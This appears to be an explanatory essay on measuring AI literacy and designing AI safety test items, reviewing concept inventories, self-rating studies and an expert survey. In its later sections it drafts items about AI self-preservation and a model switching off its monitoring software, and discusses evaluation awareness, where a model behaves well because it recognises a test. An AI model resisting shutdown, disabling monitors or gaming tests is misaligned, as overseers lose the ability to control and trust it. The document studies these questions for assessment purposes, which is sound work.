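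The only known later use of the tests involved language models. UMBC Center for AI's *Do LLMs Exhibit Cybersecurity Misconceptions?* (2025) announced a talk on joint work with Sherman and Herman, in which five models took both tests. OpenAI's o1 did best, scoring 92% on the introductory test and 72% on the advanced one, well above the students. Some of its reasoning had the same biases and overgeneralisations as theirs. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so a student who takes either test online without supervision could get most of the answers from a chatbot.

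## Existing tests of AI knowledge

Nearly all existing tests of what people know about AI measure *AI literacy*, or general knowledge and skill in understanding, using and judging AI. Safety is at most a small part of this. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews 24 publications on such measures. An earlier review by Lintner, which Verí uses as a baseline, found 16 scales by mid-2024, 13 of which only asked people to rate themselves. Researchers have since published more tests with right and wrong answers, including some that follow the concept inventory method.

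### Inventories built from misconceptions about AI

The AI Literacy Concept Inventory has 20 multiple-choice questions for middle-school students. They cover four topics, none of which is about safety: general AI concepts, logic systems, general ideas about machine learning, and supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled). *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* (Zhang, Perry and Lee, 2024) describes how the test was checked. Expert panels reviewed the questions over several rounds, and the developers watched students learning about AI and held cognitive interviews. They then tested 981 students, and used a sample of 108 to check the test before and after a course.

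The Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts, published in February 2026, is meant for a much wider group. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) defines non-experts as people who deal with AI but have no formal training or professional expertise in AI or computer science. That describes many legislators and their staff. The developers looked for misconceptions by reviewing earlier research, consulting experts and collecting their own data, then used what they found to write distractors. They revised the items after trying them on experts and non-experts.

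The way people talk about AI is one likely source of misconceptions. According to the project's web page, Radboud University's *Developing an AI Concept Inventory for Non-Experts*, words like "intelligent" and "smart" encourage a superficial understanding, and much of the field's vocabulary describes machines in human terms. Choice B of the park item, in which the robot wants to make a mess, targets this habit of describing machines as if they were human. Mannila and colleagues call their instrument a first draft, so it is too early to rely on its scores, but the misconceptions they collected could reduce the number of interviews that developers of a safety test need to conduct.

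A German test, the Concept Inventory on Machine Learning, shows how such misconceptions respond to teaching. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner, in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, used it with 83 ninth-grade students. It covers seven concepts, with one question on each about unlocking a phone by face recognition and another about generating text with ChatGPT. In most questions, students mark several statements as true or false. One statement is correct, and the others express misconceptions that earlier studies had found:

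| Misconception | What students believe |
|---|---|
| Programmed behaviour | Developers wrote out what the system does |
| Storage | The system keeps its training data and looks things up in it |
| Exactness | Its results are precise and free of error |
| Continuous learning | It goes on learning by itself while people use it |
| Autonomous data acquisition | It finds and chooses its own training data |
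| Quality through quantity | Enough data will make it work, however poor the data |

Some of these beliefs could mislead a regulator. An official who thinks developers programmed every behaviour may expect a company to find and delete the line of code behind a harmful answer. One who thinks an AI system keeps learning as people use it may expect a fault to disappear with use.

The students took the inventory before and after a three-hour workshop in which they trained an image classifier to recognise 3D-printed figurines. Their average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51, a normalised gain of 0.19, which is slightly below Hake's average for traditional physics courses.

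The gains were uneven. In both settings, students better understood the need to test a model and the difference between training a model and using it. Their understanding that developers choose the training data improved only in the questions about ChatGPT. Misconceptions about how models work internally largely persisted, including the belief that a model stores its training data. After the workshop, fewer students accepted the correct statement that ChatGPT writes text using rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop stressed developers' decisions so much that students came to think the model did less on its own. The total score rose, so it would not have shown this decline.

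The true–false format also makes the total hard to interpret. Random guessing would give about 25 points, and the students started barely above that. Most of the statements are false, so a student who rejected every true–false statement would get about 37 points, well above the average after the workshop. Some of the improvement may therefore come from students becoming more suspicious of statements about AI, which would also fit the drop on the correct statement about ChatGPT.

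Two other results matter for designing a safety test. Students changed their answers more about text generation than about face recognition, even though they had spent the workshop classifying images. A test that covers each idea in only one setting could easily overestimate or underestimate what people have learned. The number of misconceptions a student held at the start also had almost no relation to how many correct statements they learned to recognise. The study was small, but it doesn't support the idea that these misconceptions prevent people from learning the right answer.

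### Tests of general AI knowledge

Other developers write questions from a list of what people ought to know about AI, without first collecting the mistakes people make. Marie Hornberger and colleagues published a widely used example in 2023, a test for university students with 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task. One question asks which of four research fields is part of AI. The answer is natural language processing, and the wrong choices include blockchain and bioinformatics. A student who gets it wrong shows only that she does not know the term. The team later published a shorter version in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* and tested 1,465 students in three countries for *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*.

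The AI Competency Objective Scale extends this kind of test to adults in general. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) describes starting with 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cutting them to 107, and keeping 51 after testing 514 German-speaking adults. A later short form has 12 questions. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 20 questions about systems that produce text and images.

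All of these tests have an acceptable alpha for research, but the tests differ in length. The last column uses the formula for alpha to work out how closely the items are related:

| Test | Items | People tested | Alpha | Implied average correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornberger's test | 31 | University students | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test | 20 | 355 university students | 0.80 | 0.17 |
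| AI Competency Objective Scale | 51 | 514 adults | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Short form of the same scale | 12 | 2,131 adults | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The 51-item scale has the highest alpha even though its items are the most loosely related. Twelve typical items from it would have an alpha of only about 0.53. The short form's alpha is higher than that, presumably because its developers kept more closely related questions, so it probably measures something narrower.

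Even the long version of the scale could show that one department knows more than another, but it would often misjudge how much one member of staff knows. People in computing averaged 31.7 points and people in health and care averaged 26.8, a gap of about 5. The error on one person's estimated true score, calculated with the method Jorion and colleagues used for engineering inventories, is about 2.9 points.

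Markus and colleagues have some evidence that the scale measures what they intended. Scores correlated at 0.58 with 12 questions they had held back from two earlier tests, but many of the scale's own items came from the same two tests, so this evidence is less independent than it sounds. Scores also correlated at 0.42 with a five-question quiz, but the quiz tested technical computing knowledge, not how well people use AI.

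The generative AI test has better evidence on that point. Verí describes a study of 83 people in which test scores predicted performance on tasks done with generative AI better than self-rated ChatGPT skill did. But the test may be too technical for many of the people a ministry would want to assess. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues object in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) that some of its questions concern tokenisation (splitting text into small units) and retrieval-augmented generation (having a system look up documents before it answers). Most schoolteachers have never encountered these terms, so the test has the same problem with teachers that the statics and calculus inventories had with beginners.

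Other teams have written tests for schoolteachers. In *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals*, Ding, Kim and Allday (2024) cut a 31-item test to 25 items and found that teachers had a moderate level of AI literacy but answered inconsistently across topics.

These tests cover little about safety. The 51-item scale mentions it in the definition of AI ethics, next to fairness, responsibility and transparency. Only six of the items belong to the ethics category, so someone could miss every question about safety and still get a high score. A 26-item test for adults by Klein-Avraham and colleagues is somewhat closer to a safety test, because it asks about AI's effects on society and how far AI output can count as knowledge. Among 800 Israeli adults, those who knew more about these topics trusted generative AI less.

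### Why self-ratings cannot replace a test

A ministry would probably learn very little if it saved the cost of a test by asking its staff how much they know about AI. Verí pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a test, and found a correlation of 0.055 between the ratings and the test scores. If that figure held for the ministry, and both measures were roughly normally distributed, about 52% of the staff who rated themselves above the median would also score above the median on the test, compared with 50% by chance.

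The three correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. They all come from one research programme and rely on versions of one questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about self-ratings in general. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.16. The largest study accounts for 77% of the weight, but its reported results are inconsistent, because a correlation of 0.05 among that many people should be statistically significant and the study reports that it was not. Without this study, the pooled correlation is 0.11, with an interval too wide to be useful.

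Measurement error cannot explain correlations this low. In the study of 514 adults, the test had an alpha of 0.83 and the self-rating questionnaire 0.77. At those reliabilities, measurement error would reduce even a perfect correlation only to about √(0.83 × 0.77), or 0.80, and the observed correlation was 0.04. Markus and colleagues had expected a weak correlation and counted it as evidence that their test measures something other than confidence, but a bad test would also correlate weakly with self-ratings. The study of 83 people is more persuasive because it compared both measures with performance, and the test scores matched performance more closely.

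Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found a similar result in a survey of 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, using a different questionnaire and a new test, both covering the same areas of AI literacy. The final test had 18 questions set in classroom situations and an alpha of 0.85. Each part of the questionnaire correlated only weakly with each part of the test (0.07 to 0.24). The teachers' ratings were a poor guide even to which topics they knew best, since their ratings of their own grasp of AI ethics correlated at 0.11 with the questions on practical and ethical use and at 0.23 with the questions on concepts.

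The researchers also sorted the teachers into six groups by their patterns of answers. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, and another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings but scored close to average. The researchers standardised all the scores, so these teachers misjudged themselves only relative to the other teachers. When the researchers analysed teachers with and without previous AI literacy training separately, they found overestimation only among those with training. A course may raise confidence faster than knowledge, but this study cannot show that because it did not follow anyone through a course.

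Asking people about their habits may work better than asking them to rate their ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on whether and why people check what an AI system tells them. People with higher scores were more accurate in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based system. A regulator who says she always looks up a chatbot's sources gives more specific information than one who rates her AI skills at eight out of ten.

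### The Navy trainees

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier et al., 2025) examined whether tests of AI knowledge predict how well people do practical tasks, using a robotics course that Carnegie Mellon University ran for the US Navy. The six-week course included modules on what AI can do, data quality, and how to find faults in a model. Thirteen trainees took it in 2024 and another 13 in 2025.

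The first group took Hornberger's test without its sorting task. Bogart and colleagues then judged the test a poor fit because it left out generative AI and model evaluation, and some of its answers were outdated. For the second group, they dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones. They later excluded three questions whose answers they no longer trusted.

Neither version showed a significant improvement after training, although the trainees improved on short quizzes about each module. The result for the first group is close to worthless. According to the paper's text, only three trainees took the final test because of a scheduling mishap, but one of its tables gives the number as 12. All 13 trainees in the second group took the test twice, but with so few people, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. The quizzes used the same questions before and after each module, so trainees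 may have improved partly because they had already seen the questions.

The second group then took part in a competition with five military intelligence specialists. They photographed scenes to build a dataset for a robot that detects intruders, wrote about their reasoning, and chose and labelled images to train a model that recognises objects. They also took a multiple-choice test about naval scenarios, which Bogart and colleagues had planned as one more competition task and afterwards proposed as a test of AI literacy. Ten people completed every measure:

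| Task | Correlation with the general test | Correlation with the scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Written reflections | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training the model | 0.43 | 0.61 |

A sample of ten people is too small to establish Bogart and colleagues' conclusion that the scenario test was the better measure of applied AI literacy, though it may be true. With ten people, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.92, and a correlation of 0.24 with one from −0.46 to 0.76. Bogart and colleagues call the scenario test's correlations with two tasks significant, but the correlation with training the model was 0.61, below the usual significance cutoff of about 0.63 for a sample of that size.

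The general test correlated positively with all three tasks, and at 0.74 with the scenario test, so it did not clearly fail either. Hornberger's original test was never compared with AI tasks, because the first group's competition did not include any. Nobody knows whether the scenario test would measure learning, because the trainees took it only after the course.

One of its questions is about a model that predicts failures of aircraft landing gear. The maintenance reports used to check the model often say only "mechanical issue", and trainees must decide how this affects the model. In three of the four choices the model still works well, and in the fourth it may perform poorly because the labels are inconsistent. A practised test-taker could pick the fourth without knowing anything about AI, because the scenario has just described a problem. Two of the wrong choices are better distractors.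 One is that the model will improve by itself as it processes more data, and the other is that more examples will make up for vague ones. Both are close to misconceptions in the German inventory, which suggests that developers could set items in realistic work situations and still build the distractors from known mistakes.

Bogart and colleagues do not know whether the naval setting helped or whether the scenario questions required more reasoning. If the setting matters, a safety test might need separate items for engineers, hospital staff and regulators, which would multiply the work of developing it.

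### What these tests leave out

Knowledge of AI safety includes knowing how to supervise an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. Verí lists what a competent supervisor has to do. The supervisor should give the agent no more access than its task requires, notice when new evidence means the plan has to change, and know when to go back to an earlier working version if the agent does something badly wrong. The supervisor should also not accept the agent's report that it ran a check as proof that it did.

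Among the measures in the review, Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all of this, though a few cover parts of it. One set, for example, rates how well teams of people and machines prepare, act and adjust, but does not score individuals. Knowledge questions might also be the wrong format. A person can know that an agent should have limited access and still click "allow" when it asks for more. Verí therefore proposes adding a realistic task to a knowledge test, and scoring the two so that a high mark on one cannot make up for a serious failure on the other. Someone who let an agent change files during a read-only task would fail, however much she knew. Nobody has yet tried this combination.

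None of the developers above tried to measure what practitioners or policymakers understand about AI safety. Verí's review doesn't show whether anyone else has, because Verí searched for measures of AI literacy, oversight, reliance and trust, and did not try to find every scale published since mid-2024.

A team building such a test could take some of its questions from existing sources. About a quarter of the items in the AI Competency Objective Scale came from online course quizzes. AI safety courses could be a similar source, as could question sets written to test language models. Questions from either source would need new trials with people, because a course quiz may reward students for remembering the course's own phrases, and a wrong answer that a language model picks may not tempt an engineer or an official.

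## Writing AI safety questions that have a defensible answer

A question's developers must be able to defend its answer to someone who got it wrong. In mechanics they can point to Newton's laws, but in AI safety experts agree on only some of the answers. They can agree on what an experiment found, or on why the park robot tips over its bins, but they disagree about what much more capable systems will do.

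### What 111 experts knew and believed

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about this disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Field accepts that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

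The survey did not test anyone's knowledge. Respondents rated their own familiarity with eight terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four of the terms came from AI safety:

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
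| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should aim for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

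Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of people who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when that is the share who chose one of the top two ratings. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of the term, and more had if any of the remaining 63% chose "Heard of it".

People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them probably do this whenever they train a model. With broad labels, people may instead know the name without understanding what it covers. Hardly any of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed called themselves wholly unfamiliar with AI safety.

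Field's respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements formed two clusters. People who agreed with one of the first three statements below tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements form the other cluster, the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
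|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

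These clusters overlap. Since 43% thought people overstate the risks and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have held both views. The averages for safety researchers also need caution because they probably reflect the views of just seven people, as every figure in that column is a multiple of one-seventh.

### Why familiarity and concern may go together

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29% against 41%), but that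 group had only about 20 people, and chance could easily produce that gap.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. It is also plausible that worrying about AI leads people to read about it. A person's job could also explain both their knowledge and their views, since safety researchers learn the terms at work and many chose the work because they were worried. The published averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and believing that people overstate the risks. If being a safety researcher also correlated at 0.4 with knowing the term, job alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 between knowing the term and holding the belief, which is most of the correlation Field found.

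Only one part of the survey could have separated these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked about the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also learn far less from a few minutes of reading than they would from studying a field.

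The direction of cause matters when writing a test, because developers who assume that knowledge leads to concern might mark the more worried answer as correct. Worried people would then score higher whether or not they knew more.

### Four kinds of question

Whether a question can have a defensible answer depends on what it asks about:

| The question asks | Example | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
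| What a term means | What is scalable oversight? | A published definition |
| What follows from a piece of evidence | A model passes a test it had no way of failing. What does this show? | Reasoning from the stated facts |
| What a named study found | In Field's survey, what share knew at least a little about instrumental convergence? | The study's results |
| What will happen | Will advanced AI seek self-preservation? | Nothing yet |

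Questions about terms are the easiest to write, but they come closest to testing only recall. If researchers use a term in different ways, the question also needs to name the source of its definition.

Questions about studies also test memory, unless the stem gives the results and asks what they mean. The developer has to read more than the abstract. Someone who relied on Field's abstract to write the third example would put 21% in the answer key, and the people who knew the survey best would be marked wrong.

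Questions about evidence suit a concept inventory best, because the stem can give everyone the same facts and the answer depends on reasoning. They are also the hardest to write. As the cybersecurity team found, experts may disagree with the answer key because they assumed something the scenario does not mention.

Developers cannot settle the correct answer to a prediction question by taking a vote. If they marked "yes" as the answer on self-preservation because 51% of Field's experts agreed, almost half of those experts would get the question wrong. The result would also depend on whom they asked. Field asked experts whether they agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Academics leaned toward disagreement, with an average of 2.40, while safety researchers leaned toward agreement, with an average of 3.57.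 A Delphi process might bring a panel closer to agreement, but the shared prediction could still be wrong.

The distractors would be just as hard to defend. Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". Another thought the main error was believing that AI would eventually act in a way that destroys humans, and a third thought it was ruling out catastrophe. A distractor based on one of these replies could be an answer that another expert considers correct.

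A test developer could score some predictions once their outcomes are known, but a regulator running a training course cannot wait that long, and a person can guess the outcome for bad reasons. Questions about what people *ought* to do, such as whether researchers should be concerned, have no factual answer. Both kinds of item belong in an opinion survey.

### Asking what a theory claims

A question on a disputed subject can still be scored if it is about what a theory or a group claims. American survey researchers turned to this approach because of a true-or-false question about evolution. For years they had measured scientific knowledge partly by asking whether "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". Scientists agree on the answer, but people who know what scientists think may still say "false" for religious reasons. The National Science Board,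 which oversees a regular US report on science, left the question out of the 2010 edition, along with one about the big bang. According to Physics Today (2010), Board officials called the questions "flawed indicators of scientific knowledge".

In 2012 the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, gave half of its respondents the original sentence and the other half one that began "according to the theory of evolution". *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), describes this experiment. The added words raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 81%, according to figures on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog. The original question still gave low results in 2018, when only 49% answered "true", NCSE reports.

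More people could answer the new question correctly just because it is easier. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Dan Kahan therefore compared people with equal scores on an 18-item test of general science comprehension. Among people with average scores, a relatively non-religious person had about an 80% chance of answering the original question correctly, and a relatively religious person about 30%. Greater comprehension did not raise the chance among religious people. With the new opening words, the difference between the groups disappeared, and the chance of a correct answer rose with comprehension in both.

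In statistical terms, the original question had severe differential item functioning. A question about whether AI will resist control could have the same fault, with Field's two clusters in place of the religious and non-religious groups.

Kahan then applied the remedy to climate change. Most of the questions in his test began with words like "Climate scientists believe that". He also balanced the questions, so that worry about the climate would lead people to the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. For example, a worried person is likely to say correctly that scientists expect coastal flooding, but is also likely to say incorrectly that scientists expect warming to cause more skin cancer.

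About 2,000 American adults took the test. Their scores were not meaningfully related to their politics or to whether they believed humans were warming the planet, but correlated at 0.30 with general science comprehension. Most people on both the left and the right attributed nearly any alarming claim to scientists, whether or not scientists had made it. If Kahan had included only true alarming claims, people could have scored well by agreeing that everything was dangerous. An AI safety test would also need some items where the alarming answer is wrong.

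The people who scored highest on Kahan's test were also the most divided about whether humans cause global warming. If AI safety is similar, a course could teach officials exactly what safety researchers argue without bringing them any closer to agreement. A test that measured knowledge separately from belief would still correctly show that the course had succeeded.

### Whether this rewards recitation

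One objection is that people can recite what a theory claims without understanding it, and that mentioning scientists in the question could hint at the answer. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) acknowledges this concern and describes a way to check. If a new wording measures knowledge better, correct answers should correlate more strongly with knowledge of other scientific facts.

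The Board compared people's scores on a nine-point scale of factual knowledge. Those who got the "according to the theory of evolution" version right scored about 1.7 points higher than those who got it wrong. The difference was only 1.1 points for the original wording and 1.0 for another version, about the evolution of elephants. Both alternatives produced more correct answers than the original, but only the "according to the theory of evolution" version was a better measure.

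This largely answers the worry about hints, but not the one about recitation, because the other questions also tested facts. When the Board compared the three versions with understanding of the scientific process instead, it could not tell which was most closely related.

Kahan's hardest question is more difficult to answer by recitation. It asks whether climate scientists believe that sea levels would rise if the North Pole's ice cap melted. They do not, because that ice is floating and displaces as much water as it would add. Melting land ice, as in Antarctica, does raise sea levels. A person with average climate knowledge had just under a 10% chance of answering correctly. Someone who only remembers headlines about melting ice will get it wrong, though a student who has learned this example could still recite the answer.

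The surest way to write a question with a defensible answer is to ask what a theory implies in a case that test takers have not seen before. For example, the Force Concept Inventory tests Newton's third law with questions about the forces between a truck and a car, instead of having students state the law.

### From a prediction to a question about an argument

"Will advanced AI seek self-preservation?" is a prediction, but instrumental convergence is an argument, and people can work out what it implies whether or not they accept it. A park robot that has been switched off cannot earn any more points for litter. A much more capable robot might therefore try to stay on, even if nobody gave it that goal. The same reasoning applies to a system with almost any other goal. A first draft of the item might be:

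> Some researchers argue that certain smaller goals are useful for reaching almost any larger goal. This argument is called "instrumental convergence". One very capable AI system runs a city's parks, and another designs batteries. Nobody has told either system to protect itself. Which prediction follows from instrumental convergence?
>
> A. Both may end up with the same main goal, since capable systems think alike.
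> B. Neither is likely to resist being switched off, since nobody programmed it to.
> C. Both may resist being switched off, since that would stop them doing their jobs.
> D. Both may resist being switched off, since they would come to fear death.

The correct answer is C, and a person who thinks the argument is nonsense can still choose C. The argument does not predict B, though B may turn out to be true of real systems. The stem explains the term because most of Field's experts barely knew it, and officials are unlikely to know it better. Without the explanation, the item would mainly test vocabulary.

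"What do AI safety researchers believe?" would be a worse stem because safety researchers may not share a view. In Field's survey, they averaged 3.71 on the statement about self-preservation, which is not far above the neutral 3 and only slightly higher than everyone else's average. Kahan could ask what climate scientists believe because they do share a view.

C and D begin with the same words, which might help a practised test-taker narrow the choices. Developers could check for this by showing some people the four choices without the question. If far more than a quarter of them picked C, the wording would be giving the answer away.

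Test writers could also add a separate, unscored question asking whether the person finds the argument convincing. If Field's explanation for scepticism is right, people who get the item wrong will be more sceptical than those who get it right. If the two groups are equally sceptical, misunderstanding this argument is probably not what makes people doubt it.

### What follows when a model passes a safety test

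The second draft item starts from a real assessment. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They relied only on the company's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it appeared without redactions.

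The reason matters because a finding of low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. A month later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

An item could ask what METR concluded, but it would reward people for having read one review. The reasoning is more useful. The simplest version would be "A model passes a safety test. Is it safe?" Cautious people would say no to this without thinking, and experts would ask what "safe" meant. A second version might describe a weak model that passes and ask about its more capable successor. Experts could reasonably object that the successor's training might be different. The draft below therefore keeps the same model and changes only what it can do:

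> An AI model works on a company's computers, where software monitors its actions. A test recorded only whether this software stayed on. It did in all 500 sessions, so the model passed. Engineers then ordered the model to switch the software off, and it tried but could not find a way. The company now plans to give the model new tools that would make that easy. What does the pass show about how the model will behave with the new tools?
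>
> A. It will leave the software on, since it did so in every session.
> B. It will switch the software off, since it will have the ability.
> C. Very little, since it could not have failed the test.
> D. Very little, since tests reveal nothing about AI models.

The answer is C. Suppose that before the test there was a 10% chance that the model was *willing*, meaning that it would switch the software off if it could. A model that can't switch it off will pass whether or not it is willing, so the chance is still 10% after it passes.

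Now suppose instead that the model had the ability, and that a willing model would have had only a 10% chance of getting through all 500 sessions without using it. An unwilling model would always pass. The chance that a model which passed is willing would then be

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%.

The same pass is strong evidence in one case and no evidence in the other. The question includes the sentence "The test recorded nothing else" because a record of failed attempts would have shown that the model was willing. Without that sentence, an expert might assume that the engineers had looked for attempts and found none, which would make the pass more informative and C harder to defend.

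A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and notes that such "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. If a willing and able model had a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well for that reason, it would pass 55% of the time. The chance that a model which passed is willing would then be about 6% instead of 1%. The draft leaves this complication out because C is correct either way, but another item could cover it.

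A companion item could change one fact, so that the model switches the software off at once when the engineers order it to. The 500 sessions would then be some evidence that the model does not switch the software off unprompted. Someone who distrusts every test would get this item wrong, just as someone who trusts every test would get the original wrong. Together, the two items would provide some of the balance that Kahan built into his climate test.

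### The wrong answers are still hypotheses

Nobody has interviewed engineers or officials about either draft. Each distractor is a guess about a mistake that people might make:

| Choice | Suspected mistake | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| First item, A | Instrumental convergence means that systems come to share one main goal | The word "convergence" suggests it |
| First item, B | AI systems do only what developers wrote into them | German students held a similar belief about machine learning |
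| First item, D | Machines acquire human instincts | People often describe AI in human terms |
| Second item, A | Good behaviour in a test will continue when circumstances change | Other products often work this way |
| Second item, B | A system that can do harm will do it | Films, and general worry about AI |
| Second item, D | No test of an AI model tells us anything | General distrust of AI companies |

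Developers would have to check these guesses against written answers to the stems without the answer options, and keep only the distractors that several people gave. Interviews would have to show that people chose each one for the suspected reason. One person might pick A in the second item because she thinks 500 sessions is a large sample, and another because he overlooked the failed attempt, and they would need different explanations.

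It is also possible that AI safety has few misconceptions of the kind that physics has. The closest large study, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 960 people in the United States. Its 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot are based on real incidents and illustrate 12 ways such systems fail. In one, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy.

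Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's output, such as made-up facts. They were often unaware of failures that began in earlier decisions about design and release, such as how developers collected and used data. A similar gap in a regulator's knowledge could be serious, because she might check a system's answers without asking how the company built it.

But a blind spot differs from a misconception, because a person who has never thought about training data has no false belief for a distractor to attract. She may choose any plausible answer, and a different one next week. Li and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one scenario instead of giving everyone a series of related ones, so the design was not suited to showing whether a person repeats the same mistake. Their participants were also members of the public, and engineers probably have different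 blind spots.

The study also shows how hard it is to write an answer key for realistic cases. Li and colleagues wrote each scenario to illustrate a particular kind of failure. After eight experts in responsible AI reviewed the classifications, the researchers reclassified two scenarios and noted additional plausible failures for four more. A quarter of the scenarios therefore needed a different answer or had more than one reasonable answer.

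The beliefs in Field's clusters are more stable than blind spots, but most of them are predictions, so nobody can yet call them mistakes. The best candidates for misconceptions are beliefs about how current systems work, such as the idea that developers program every behaviour by hand. These beliefs contradict established facts, and researchers have found them among school students. The number of engineers or officials who share them is unknown.

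Developers could find out whether officials' mistakes recur by collecting written answers from two separate groups, some months apart, and asking each person about several related scenarios. If the same mistakes appeared in both groups, developers could use them to write distractors. Individuals would not need to be perfectly consistent, since physics students were not either. If the mistakes differed each time, the items could still contribute to a total score, but a trainer could not use the wrong answers to decide what to teach.

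## Keeping a test valid as the field changes

An item can go wrong after years of working well. It may become easier or harder, its official answer may become false, or the people who take the test may come to need different knowledge. Developers need a different check for each problem:

| What changes | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The item's difficulty | The park robot becomes a famous story | The item gets easier compared with the rest of the test |
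| The correct answer | AI systems become good at something the key says they do badly | Experts check the key again |
| The knowledge people need | Officials have to oversee AI agents as well as chatbots | Someone studies what the job now involves |

### Items that get easier or harder

*Item parameter drift* is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for people of the same ability. If newspapers started using the park robot to explain what can go wrong in AI training, many readers would recognise the item and remember its answer, including some who could not apply the idea to any other system.

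In the two-parameter model, a person of average ability has about a 0.35 chance of getting an item right if its discrimination *a* is 1.2 and its difficulty *b* is 0.5. If publicity lowers *b* to −0.5, her chance rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65, though her ability has not changed. If five items on a 25-item test drifted this far, her expected score would rise by about 1.5 points. A ministry that compared this year's staff with those of five years ago could mistake the rise for an effect of its training.

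Drift matters more when tracking one person over several years than when a ministry tests people just before and after a two-day course. *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* simulated people taking a computerised test twice. Changes in item difficulty most influenced how often the method wrongly detected a change in a person's ability, and the study advises testers to check for drift first.

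Norms go out of date for the same reason. According to Verí, the median German-speaking adult scores 8 points on the 12-item short form of the AI Competency Objective Scale. If the items become easier, people who score 8 will fall below the median without knowing any less.

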